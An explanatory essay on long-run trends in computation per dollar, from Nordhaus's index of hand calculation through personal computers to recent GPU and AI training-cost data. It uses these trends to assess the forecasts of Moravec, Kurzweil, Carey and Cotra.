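# Long-run trends in the cost of computation, from Nordhaus to AI Impacts

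## Why forecasters need computation per dollar, not transistor counts

The cost of computation is the money needed to do a given amount of arithmetic. For most of history it was the wage of a clerk with pen and paper. Mechanical calculators lowered it slowly from the late nineteenth century, and electronic computers lowered it very fast from the 1940s. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that the inflation-adjusted price of a standard calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

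Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) follow the price of computation because AI systems need enormous amounts of it, especially in training, when a developer fits a model to data. A forecaster with an estimate of the computation a future system needs can use the price trend to work out when a company or government could afford it. This requires data on price-performance, the computing performance that a unit of money buys. Instead, popular accounts of computing progress usually cite Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Component counts and prices are different measures, though they have often moved together and many writers treat them as the same thing.

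### Units and the spending identity

The usual unit of AI arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A machine's speed is its number of FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Dividing the speed by the purchase price gives FLOP/s per dollar, a convenient figure because makers publish speeds and sellers publish prices. For most forecasts the more useful figure is FLOP per dollar, the total computation that a dollar buys over the machine's working life. The conversion needs two more numbers:

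FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s per dollar × working life in seconds × utilisation

A chip's peak performance is the speed calculated from its specifications. Real programs fall short of this peak, for example because the arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real program achieves.

Suppose a chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, costs $30,000 and runs for four years at 40% utilisation. Its peak speed per dollar is about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Four years contain about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, so each dollar buys about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then uses up about $6 million of hardware.

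The developer has to spend much more than that up front, because finishing the run in 100 days takes about 2,900 of these chips, which cost $87 million. The run uses about 7% of the chips' working life. The example also leaves out electricity, buildings and cooling. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, so if the $6 million covered the servers, the full cost would be closer to $10 million.

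With FLOP per dollar in hand, a second equation follows:

affordable computation = spending × FLOP per dollar

This is true by definition, but it separates two quantities with different causes. Chip design, manufacturing and sellers' margins determine FLOP per dollar, while investors and governments decide how much to spend. Logarithmic growth rates (the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity) are the easiest to work with, because the rates of the two quantities add. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the logarithmic rate, so a logarithmic rate of 35% a year means a doubling about every two years.

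### What a transistor count leaves out

These equations do not include the number of transistors on a chip. That number affects FLOP per dollar only through several intermediate steps, each of which can change independently.

The most obvious thing transistor counts leave out is price. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the world's AI work. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, but release prices doubled about every five years. If both rates hold for the same chips, speed per dollar doubles about every two years.

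Precision, the number of bits used to store each number, matters just as much. Fewer bits allow faster but coarser arithmetic. On the same family of chips, speed in 64-bit arithmetic doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years, as NVIDIA prioritised the coarser formats that AI uses. The same growth in transistor counts can therefore accompany quite different growth in speed, depending on the kind of arithmetic. Architecture, meaning how designers arrange the transistors, can change speed abruptly. An ordinary NVIDIA core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while the Tensor Core, introduced in 2017, performed 64 of each. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, which makes it harder for programs to achieve high utilisation, meaning to keep the arithmetic units busy.

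Moore was describing density. According to Nordhaus, Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors per square inch had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit, and he expected this to continue. A decade later he thought the pace had slowed. Nordhaus gives the revised doubling time as 18 months, but *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) gives Moore's own figure of 24 months.

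The discrepancy matters for a well-known comparison. Nordhaus built an index of computer power, in which a person calculating by hand scores one, and found that from 1982 to 2001 it grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied. He took the law as a doubling every 18 months, or 46% a year in logarithmic terms, so computer power must have grown by about 64% a year. Other versions of the law give other gaps:

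| Moore's law as a doubling every | Logarithmic growth a year | Computer power (64%) compared with the law | Difference after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Moore, 1965) | 69% | 5 points slower | about 2.6-fold |
| 18 months (Nordhaus's version) | 46% | 18 points faster | about 30-fold |
| 24 months (Moore, 1975) | 35% | 30 points faster | about 270-fold |

Someone who extrapolated transistor density from 1982 using Moore's two-year doubling time would have underestimated the growth in computer power by 2001 by a factor of about 270.

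Much of the difference probably came from clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. In Nordhaus's data, typical clock speed rose about 30% a year between the machines of the 1980s and those of the 1990s, and adding that to 35% for density gives almost exactly the observed 64%. The periods do not quite match, so some of this agreement is luck. Kurzweil reached a similar result by reasoning alone, arguing that when transistors shrink, electrons have less distance to travel and circuits run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every two years as density doubles.

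Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued that the most appropriate measure to track is computational speed per unit cost. His first reason was that it captures many kinds of innovation, including denser chips and improvements in computer design such as pipelining (starting one instruction before the last has finished), parallel processing and caches (small, fast memories close to the processor). His second was that it allows comparisons across different technologies. He considered integrated circuits the fifth technology to drive the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Speed per dollar can be measured even for a relay machine, which has no transistors to count. It can also be used after integrated circuits are replaced. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and price-performance to keep growing with some other technology.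 The drawback is that speed per dollar depends on how one measures speed, a difficulty that counting transistors avoids.

### The 1-MIPS decades

Better price-performance does not guarantee that researchers compute more, because spending can fall at the same time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) described this happening between 1960 and 1990. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, while the power available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS (one million machine instructions per second, an older unit than FLOP/s).

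In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of a MIPS. In the 1960s they used medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars and provided about the same. Military funding fell sharply around 1970, and for almost all of the next decade laboratories worked on PDP-10 computers with just under 1 MIPS. Funding recovered in the early 1980s, but more research groups shared it, and many bought a Vax, which provided 1 MIPS for $100,000. The same power cost about $10,000 in a workstation by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in a personal computer by 1990. Researchers had used each fall in price to buy more machines for more people. The power behind individual programs began to double yearly only after 1990, when there was no cheaper machine worth buying, and it reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

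A forecaster in 1960 who predicted hardware progress perfectly but assumed constant budgets per project would have overestimated the computing behind a typical AI program in 1990 by a factor of about 100,000.

Moravec drew the stronger conclusion that a lack of computing power had held AI back. The economist Hanson (1998) challenged this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He argued that if progress depends on the median researcher's computer, funders could have sped it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990, and he had not. Hanson added that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by processing speed.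 Those researchers preferred problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew.

Moravec replied that the AI field could never have afforded a serious supercomputer, even by pooling decades of budgets. Some laboratories received a parallel computer called the CM-2, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one, when his desktop computer delivered 20. Moving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have multiplied those sites' computing power by 100, which he equated to about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, those sites would still have come out ahead after such a cut.

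Moravec then sketched a model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The thousand succeed in year 20. If a funder keeps only 125 of them and gives them faster machines, the hardware is ready in year 17. With ten researchers it is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson answered that the model needed a production function, a rule that gives the rate of successful trials for any mix of researchers and machines. Hanson was right, and Moravec had already conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. So the exchange leaves open how much faster AI would have progressed with better machines. It does not affect the record of which machines the programs ran on, which is what matters for the spending identity.

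### Two forecasts that used the trend

By 2018 the situation had reversed, and the computation used in the largest AI experiments was growing far faster than hardware was getting cheaper. OpenAI had estimated that it grew 300,000-fold in six years, from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.5 months. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could pay for this growth.

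He took the cost of computation to fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, where the faster figure came from the long-run record and the slower one from recent hardware. On these assumptions the bill for the largest experiment grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government, at 1% of GDP or $200 billion, in 5 to 6. If new hardware made computation a further thousand times cheaper, that would add 3 or 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. (His footnotes contain a slip. They treat the 0.97 years in which computation grew tenfold as 0.97 orders of magnitude a year. Correcting it brings the company and government limits forward by less than half a year.)

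Hardware prices make little difference to this result. The two price trends differ by a factor of three, but the government's limit moves by only about a year because spending drove most of the growth. The conclusion has held up well. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, finds that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, less than half the earlier pace. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Under the old trend, it would have used roughly 100 million times as much.

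Ajeya Cotra used the same accounting for a longer forecast in her 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, where she estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, or fall tenfold in a little over eight years, and made separate assumptions about spending and better algorithms. The price trend matters a great deal over such long periods, because 30 years at Carey's faster rate would make computation cheaper by 7.5 orders of magnitude, compared with only 2.5 at his slower rate.

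### Spending and price-performance since 2018

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that spending, the first term of the identity, has contributed more than computation per dollar to recent growth in training computation. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018. It attributes about 40% of that growth to larger clusters of chips and about a third to longer training runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for more powerful chips. Developers have to pay for more chips or for longer use of the same chips, so both count as spending. Newer chips also tend to cost more, so not all of the remaining quarter comes from better price-performance. Utilisation may have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

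*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPU performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year.

Training computation has grown fivefold a year. The 30% annual improvement in price-performance in that 2026 paper accounts for about one sixth of this growth in logarithmic terms, so spending must have grown nearly fourfold a year to supply the rest. The share from price-performance is somewhat higher if the 30% leaves out gains from moving to lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that company spending on computation was growing at similar rates, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The match is only approximate because these totals include the cost of running models as well as training them.

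A forecaster who knew exactly how FLOP per dollar would change but ignored budgets would therefore have missed most of the recent growth. But budgets cannot keep rising this fast for long. Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and three more years of fourfold annual growth would take it above $2.5 trillion. Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. As these sources of growth weaken, more of any further growth will have to come from price-performance.

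### Why a given capability gets cheaper faster than hardware

FLOP per dollar gives the price of an operation, but the number of operations that a task requires has also been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do so for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. A 30% annual improvement in hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of only about 1.5 over the same 18 months.

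Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found a slower overall decline, of five- to tenfold a year, in data from 2024 and 2025. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should already keep prices close to cost. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed about a threefold reduction each year to better algorithms, which reach the same score with fewer operations. Competition plausibly explains part of the rest. Roodman and Bye similarly suggest that companies can charge a premium when a level of performance is new, which would help explain why prices fall 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

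Epoch AI concludes that software progress also reduces the training computation needed for a given capability several-fold each year, although different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A forecast of capabilities therefore needs a term for software as well as terms for spending and FLOP per dollar. FLOP per dollar is also an incomplete measure of hardware for running models, because memory and communication between chips matter too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

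The 13-fold figure also describes the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and many customers buy something else. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted the posted prices of AI services for model quality and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models process many more tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) before they answer. The quality adjustment is also fragile. When Zhu excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination, the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, even though the ranking of models hardly changed.

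## How Nordhaus built a cost index from hand calculation to the personal computer

Economists had studied computer prices since the 1960s, but their series began with the mainframe. Nordhaus wanted to compare the electronic era with what came before it, so he also included adding machines and clerks with pen and paper. He gathered prices and performance figures for 253 devices, up to the personal computers of 2006. Hand calculation is the natural starting point because, by his estimate, fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the calculator industry began growing rapidly in the 1870s.

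Nordhaus's index of computer power is set to one for a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. A million units of computation would therefore take that person a million seconds, or 278 hours.

### A chain of speed measures

Nordhaus used different measures for different eras and linked them, because no single test suits all 253 devices. A clerk cannot run the programs used to rate modern computers, and most early machines could only add.

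For machines up to about 1944, Nordhaus relied on addition time and assumed that a machine without a multiplication function multiplied by repeated addition. In a 1909 book, the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs calculator. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, averaging 75 seconds on the addition problems to the operator's 120. The champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, but Japanese licensing standards suggest that an abacus user at the lowest grade was only about 10% faster than hand calculation.

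To compare adding machines with computers, Nordhaus used a formula from Moravec, which defines computing power as the information a machine delivers per second:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The top half estimates the information in one operation, in bits. An operation carries more information the more alternatives the machine had. The 6 is roughly the number of bits needed to pick an instruction, since Moravec assumed 32 instructions and picking one takes five bits. The term log₂(memory) is the number of bits needed to pick a location in memory, so doubling the memory adds only one bit. The word length is the number of bits in each number the machine handles. The bottom half is the average time per operation, in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication.

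For hand calculation, the average time is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or 16.1 seconds. Nordhaus gives the clerk a memory of one decimal digit, or 3.32 bits. If the word is the five digits of the test, or 16.6 bits, the numerator is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, and the score is almost exactly one.

For many computers built between 1944 and 1972, Nordhaus could use a more detailed formula. Knight (1966), in *Changes in Computer Performance*, rated 225 computers by dividing a memory term by the time taken by a million typical operations, including time spent waiting for input and output. Knight found the typical mix by tracing about 15 million operations on two IBM scientific machines and over a million on a commercial one. Roughly 70% of these operations were steps other than addition and multiplication, such as branching and loading data, which Moravec's formula ignores.

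The memory term has a weaker basis, because Knight could not measure how memory affects performance and instead asked 43 engineers, programmers and other practitioners for their opinions. Based on their answers, he raised memory capacity to the power of 0.5 for scientific work and 0.333 for commercial work, so quadrupling the memory doubles the scientific score. Nordhaus prints the formula without this exponent, which would make the score quadruple instead. The omission may well be harmless, because he appears to have used Knight's published ratings rather than recalculating them.

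Knight's results are also hard to reproduce. The Shape of Code blog post *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted his data to test Grosch's law, which holds that computing power rises with the square of a system's cost. The new exponent for commercial work was 2.38, close to Knight's 2.18. For scientific work it was 3.56, compared with Knight's 1.92, and no adjustment brought it down. Knight also never explained where he got his rental prices. Nordhaus built his own cost figures, so the doubts about rents matter less to his index than the opinions behind the memory term.

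The next link is MIPS, which mainframe makers used to compare their machines. Nordhaus (2002) called it a misleading benchmark in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of the work, because it counts instructions regardless of how much each one accomplishes. He likened this to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. In practice, MIPS ratings came to measure performance relative to the Vax 11/780, which counts as exactly 1 MIPS. In the units of the 2007 article, the Vax is about 150 million times as powerful as a person calculating by hand.

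For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks that time a computer on a fixed set of programs. The main one comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium. The 2000 version of this benchmark included data compression, chess, face recognition and a simulation of quantum chromodynamics (the physics of quarks). Scores on each new version can be converted to the previous version's scale by using machines that were rated on both.

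### The cost of an hour of computing

The other half of the index is hourly cost, which for a clerk is mostly the wage. For a machine, Nordhaus charged 10% of the purchase price a year for real interest and another 10% for depreciation, and spread the total over 2,000 hours of use a year. On this basis, a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. He then added operating costs, which were a substantial part of the total for many machines. Finally, he divided the hourly cost by the computation done in an hour to get the price of computation.

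These assumptions are simple, and the depreciation rate looks too low. If the cost of a computation falls 45% a year in logarithmic terms, an old computer should lose value at about that rate. A 45% depreciation rate would raise the charge on the $1,000 machine to 27.5 cents an hour. This would reduce the gain over hand calculation by a factor of up to 2.75, because a clerk's wage does not depend on depreciation. The higher rate would hardly change the growth rates between generations of computers, since it raises the cost of each.

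The 2,000 hours represent an office working year. A data centre running the same machine around the clock would pay about 2.3 cents an hour in capital charges, so Nordhaus's price levels do not apply directly to AI training.

### What the index shows

Between 1850 and 2006, computer power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, and computation per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by a factor of 7.1 trillion. Measured against wages, the gain was a factor of 73 trillion, because real wages rose about tenfold. All three measures grew by 18% to 21% a year. In his conclusion, Nordhaus gives the constant-dollar gain as about 2 trillion, but that is the figure for computer power, and he probably took it from the wrong row of his table.

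A million units of computation cost around $500 by hand and about $6 × 10^-11 in 2006. Nordhaus roughly equates 475 units of computer power with one FLOP/s, so a dollar bought about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP in 2006.

The long-run average hides a sharp break. Before the Second World War the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, and they were expensive. Nordhaus searched for the year that best divides the slow period from the fast one and found 1944, though the data cannot clearly separate it from neighbouring years. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of cost that could change slope in 1945 and every ten years after that. The slopes convert into doubling times for computation per dollar:

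| Period | Fall in cost a year (logarithmic) | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years | about 380 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 10.7 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 3.8 years |

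The rate of improvement before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rates from 1945 onwards compound to a nearly 3-trillion-fold gain, so almost all of the progress since 1850 came in the 61 years after 1945.

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are clearly significant changes in slope. The slowdown after 1975 is borderline, and the apparent slowing after 1995 could easily be noise. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown after 1975. He also could not date it firmly, because a second method, comparing the typical machine of each decade, gives an earlier date. Computation per dollar grew about 1,700-fold in the decade after 1985, whereas extrapolating from the data of 1975 to 1985 would have predicted about ninefold growth.

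Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the speed of the median machine rose only 8% a year, while the cost of computation fell 29% a year. The likely reason is that small, cheap computers entered the sample. The median machine's memory shrank over the same period, which supports this explanation.

### How far to trust the chain

Linking several measures across a trillionfold change could let errors build up. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run plain arithmetic on a Dell computer with a 1.7 GHz processor. The computer did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Nordhaus put these times into Moravec's formula, which gave a performance of 4.7 × 10^11 times that of hand calculation. His chained index gave 4.1 × 10^11 for the same machine, and he concluded that there was no obvious drift.

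The agreement is less exact than it looks. Weighting the Dell's times seven to one gives 3.5 × 10^-10 seconds per operation, compared with 16.1 seconds for the clerk, a ratio of 4.6 × 10^10. The memory and word-length terms must account for the remaining factor of ten. But with a 32-bit word and the typical memory that Nordhaus reports for 2000 to 2006, the numerator of the printed formula is about 56, which is 3.5 times the clerk's 16. The result should therefore be about 1.6 × 10^11, and Nordhaus does not explain the difference in the article. Even so, the chained index would be only 2.6 times too high after a rise of eleven orders of magnitude, which hardly affects the long-run growth rate.

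Nordhaus's revisions also indicate how uncertain the estimates are. The tables in his draft imply that the Vax was 27 million times as powerful as hand calculation. By 2007 he had raised this figure to 150 million, even though he also assumed a faster clerk than in the draft, which allowed 10 seconds for an addition and two minutes for a multiplication. He also moved the break in trend from 1940 to 1944. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* reproduces the figures from an early draft, with a warning that they seem to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude.

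Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size, spread over the 90 years before 1945, would change the growth rate by a little over one percentage point a year, which is far too little to explain the break in trend.

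The benchmarks for recent machines are a more serious problem for anyone interested in growth rates. An ideal index would weight each task by its economic importance, but none of these benchmarks does. For 30 machines tested in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved 38% a year on one office benchmark and 24% on another. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar improved 52% a year on a benchmark of ordinary desktop programs, compared with 62% on Nordhaus's index. Over ten years that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7.

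The index also leaves out the cost and benefits of software, and improvements such as reliability, portability and internet connections. Nordhaus thought that, because of these omissions, the index if anything understated the fall in price. A computer of 1950 could not have run today's programs at any reasonable price, so an index based on today's tasks would show a larger fall. This is a good argument about the value of computers to their users, but it is less relevant to forecasters who want the price of arithmetic, because new kinds of task do not lower the price of an addition.

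### Why official price indexes fall more slowly

From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell 19% a year relative to general prices, while Nordhaus's index of the price of computation fell 51% a year over almost the same period. (His table gives 19% for the government index, but his text gives 23%.) Over 35 years, computers would become about 700 times cheaper at the government's rate, and computation about 50 million times cheaper at Nordhaus's.

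The government uses a hedonic price index, which corrects for quality by pricing a product's features, such as memory size. Nordhaus's first explanation for the gap is that these features describe a computer's components, not its performance. One official formula for personal computers included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine had a modem or speakers, but no measure of how fast it ran programs. If buyers pay little extra for a component that greatly improves performance, the index will miss much of the gain. The estimates can also be unstable. Nordhaus's draft cites a study of desktop computers from 1989 to 1992 in which the estimated annual price decline ranged from 10% to 37%, depending on the specification of the equation.

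His second explanation, which he considers more important, is that computers increasingly do things other than compute. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and the box, whose prices fall more slowly. An official index averages price changes across all these components, whereas Nordhaus divides the computer's full price by its computing performance alone.

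Nordhaus supposes that computation made up all of a computer's value in 1965 and a quarter in 2005. Removing the extras would then change the fall in the price of computation from 45% to 48% a year, which widens the gap with the official index. The same assumption can also show how much of that gap the extras could explain. If computation's share fell steadily, it averaged about 62% over the period, so an index of the whole package would fall about 30% a year even if the extras never became cheaper. That is still faster than the official index's 19%, so the extras cannot explain the whole gap. Part of the remainder probably comes from the component problem and from the official category's inclusion of printers and other peripherals.

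The official index for semiconductors supports the second explanation. It fell 51% a year from 1990 to 2004, close to the 58% annual decline that Nordhaus found in the cost of computation from 1990 to 2002. Official statistics recorded very fast progress in chips, but most of it did not show up in the official prices of finished computers. The performance-based index is the better guide for forecasting AI hardware.

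### A trillionfold gain and economic welfare

Nordhaus argued that as computation became cheaper, people used it for less valuable purposes, so the benefit of one more calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost. The computer power available per hour worked in the United States rose from about 0.001 units in 1900 to one unit by mid-century and 10^12 in 2005. This increase does not mean that people became trillions of times better off, because nobody would have paid a clerk to do most of those calculations.

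The contribution of better computers to the economy is roughly their rate of improvement multiplied by their share of the capital stock. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of US capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so a given rate of improvement contributed about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945. This helps explain why the fast progress of the 1940s and 1950s had little visible effect on the economy.

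### Extending the index to 2022

The most direct sequel is *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, by the University of Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023). They linked three versions of the SPEC benchmark and matched the scores to the release prices of central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. They fitted slopes for three periods, much as Nordhaus had done. Their rates use base-10 logarithms, so a reader has to multiply them by 2.303 before comparing them with his.

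After conversion, the average cost of CPU computation fell 45% a year from 2000 to 2005, 21% from 2005 to 2015 and only 3% from 2015 to 2022. The doubling time of performance per dollar rose from 1.5 years to 3.3 and then to 21. One cause of the slowdown is the end of Dennard scaling around 2004. Until then, engineers could shrink transistors without increasing the power used per unit of chip area. Heat then limited clock speeds, so designers added more processing cores instead.

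The average of 3% combines very different results. After 2015, the cost still fell 12% a year when measured by throughput on integer programs, with many tasks running at once, but it rose 14% a year when measured by the time for a single floating-point task. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up prices, and that supply problems may have raised them further after 2020.

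The cost per FLOP/s of graphics processors fell faster, by about 33% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 19% a year from then until 2022. A combined index depends heavily on the share of the world's computing assumed to have moved to them. If their share was 1% in 2006 and grew 10% a year, the combined cost fell only 4% a year after 2015. If the share grew 30% a year, reaching about half by 2022, the cost fell 19% a year.

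Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline in computing costs slowed in the mid-2010s, which would put it a decade after the slowdown in economic productivity. They infer that firms had enough computing power but lacked the skills and organisation to use it well. Their estimates only partly support the mid-2010s date. Throughput kept improving at its old pace until about 2015, but after 2005 the cost of computation fell only half as fast as before, even in the estimates that include graphics processors.

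Unlike the old series, the new one covers chips rather than whole computers, leaves out operating costs, and draws on benchmark results mostly from high-end servers. But the slowdown is much too large for these differences to explain easily. Had Nordhaus's 61% a year continued from 2006 to 2022, computation per dollar would have grown about 17,000-fold. At the rates for graphics processors, the most favourable in the paper, it grew about 70-fold.

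## Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves and the forecasts drawn from them

Moravec, whose formula Nordhaus borrowed for early machines, had already drawn his own cost curve to forecast when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become affordable. Kurzweil reused some of Moravec's data, fitted a curve that steepens over time, and forecast a date for the same event. Enough time has passed to test both forecasts.

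### Moravec's chart

For 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, Moravec plotted the MIPS that $1,000 would buy. His points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Calculators became about a thousand times faster than hand methods between 1900 and 1940, a doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980, the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold, a doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

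Moravec attributed the acceleration to competition and the use of computers to design computers. The time to bring a new generation to market fell from two years in the early 1980s to under nine months. He noted that engineers had predicted the end of progress in the mid-1970s, when the details on chips approached 3 micrometres, but that progress had sped up instead. Nordhaus's index supports only part of this account, because its growth slowed for a decade after 1975 before its fastest growth began.

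The recent points matter most for the claim of acceleration, and Moravec did not collect all of them. In the caption of *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) credits a New York University computer architecture class with the data for 1987 to 1994.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million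 MIPS.

The last step depends on scaling by volume. Moravec also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neuron count would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume. He does not explain why volume is the better guide.

Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess. That is one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue narrowly beat, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so a brain estimate ten times higher would have passed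 the same check with an assumed efficiency of one three-hundredth.

The estimate also assumes very efficient software. It allows 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could reach a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would use one to do what a person could do. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. On this basis, he forecast 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

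The forecast could come true even if the yearly doubling slowed. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that personal computers costing a few thousand dollars passed 100 MIPS in 1997. If that means roughly 40 MIPS per $1,000, the target was 21 doublings away. Yearly doublings would reach it in 2018, doublings every 18 months in 2029, and doublings every two years around 2040.

### Grace's check in 2015

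Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, asked what Moravec's brain would cost at current prices. She first had to convert MIPS into FLOP/s. For this she used a relationship that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to existing computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

Grace's conversion turns Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had estimated that each FLOP/s of computing capacity cost about $10^-13 an hour, so hardware matching Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour. Grace wrote that if his estimate, her conversion and the prices were right, and if hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution."

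Hardware prices were close to Moravec's extrapolation. His chart implied about $1 for a billion FLOP/s in 2015, and AI Impacts had found $3. Moravec's and Grace's dates differed mostly because they used different price thresholds. Grace expected someone to build a human-level machine once it cost $1 million, because a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years is worth about that much. Her threshold is a thousand times higher than Moravec's $1,000, which brings the date forward by a little over a decade. Her reasoning is stronger than his, because a $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, and employers would start buying long before the price fell that far.

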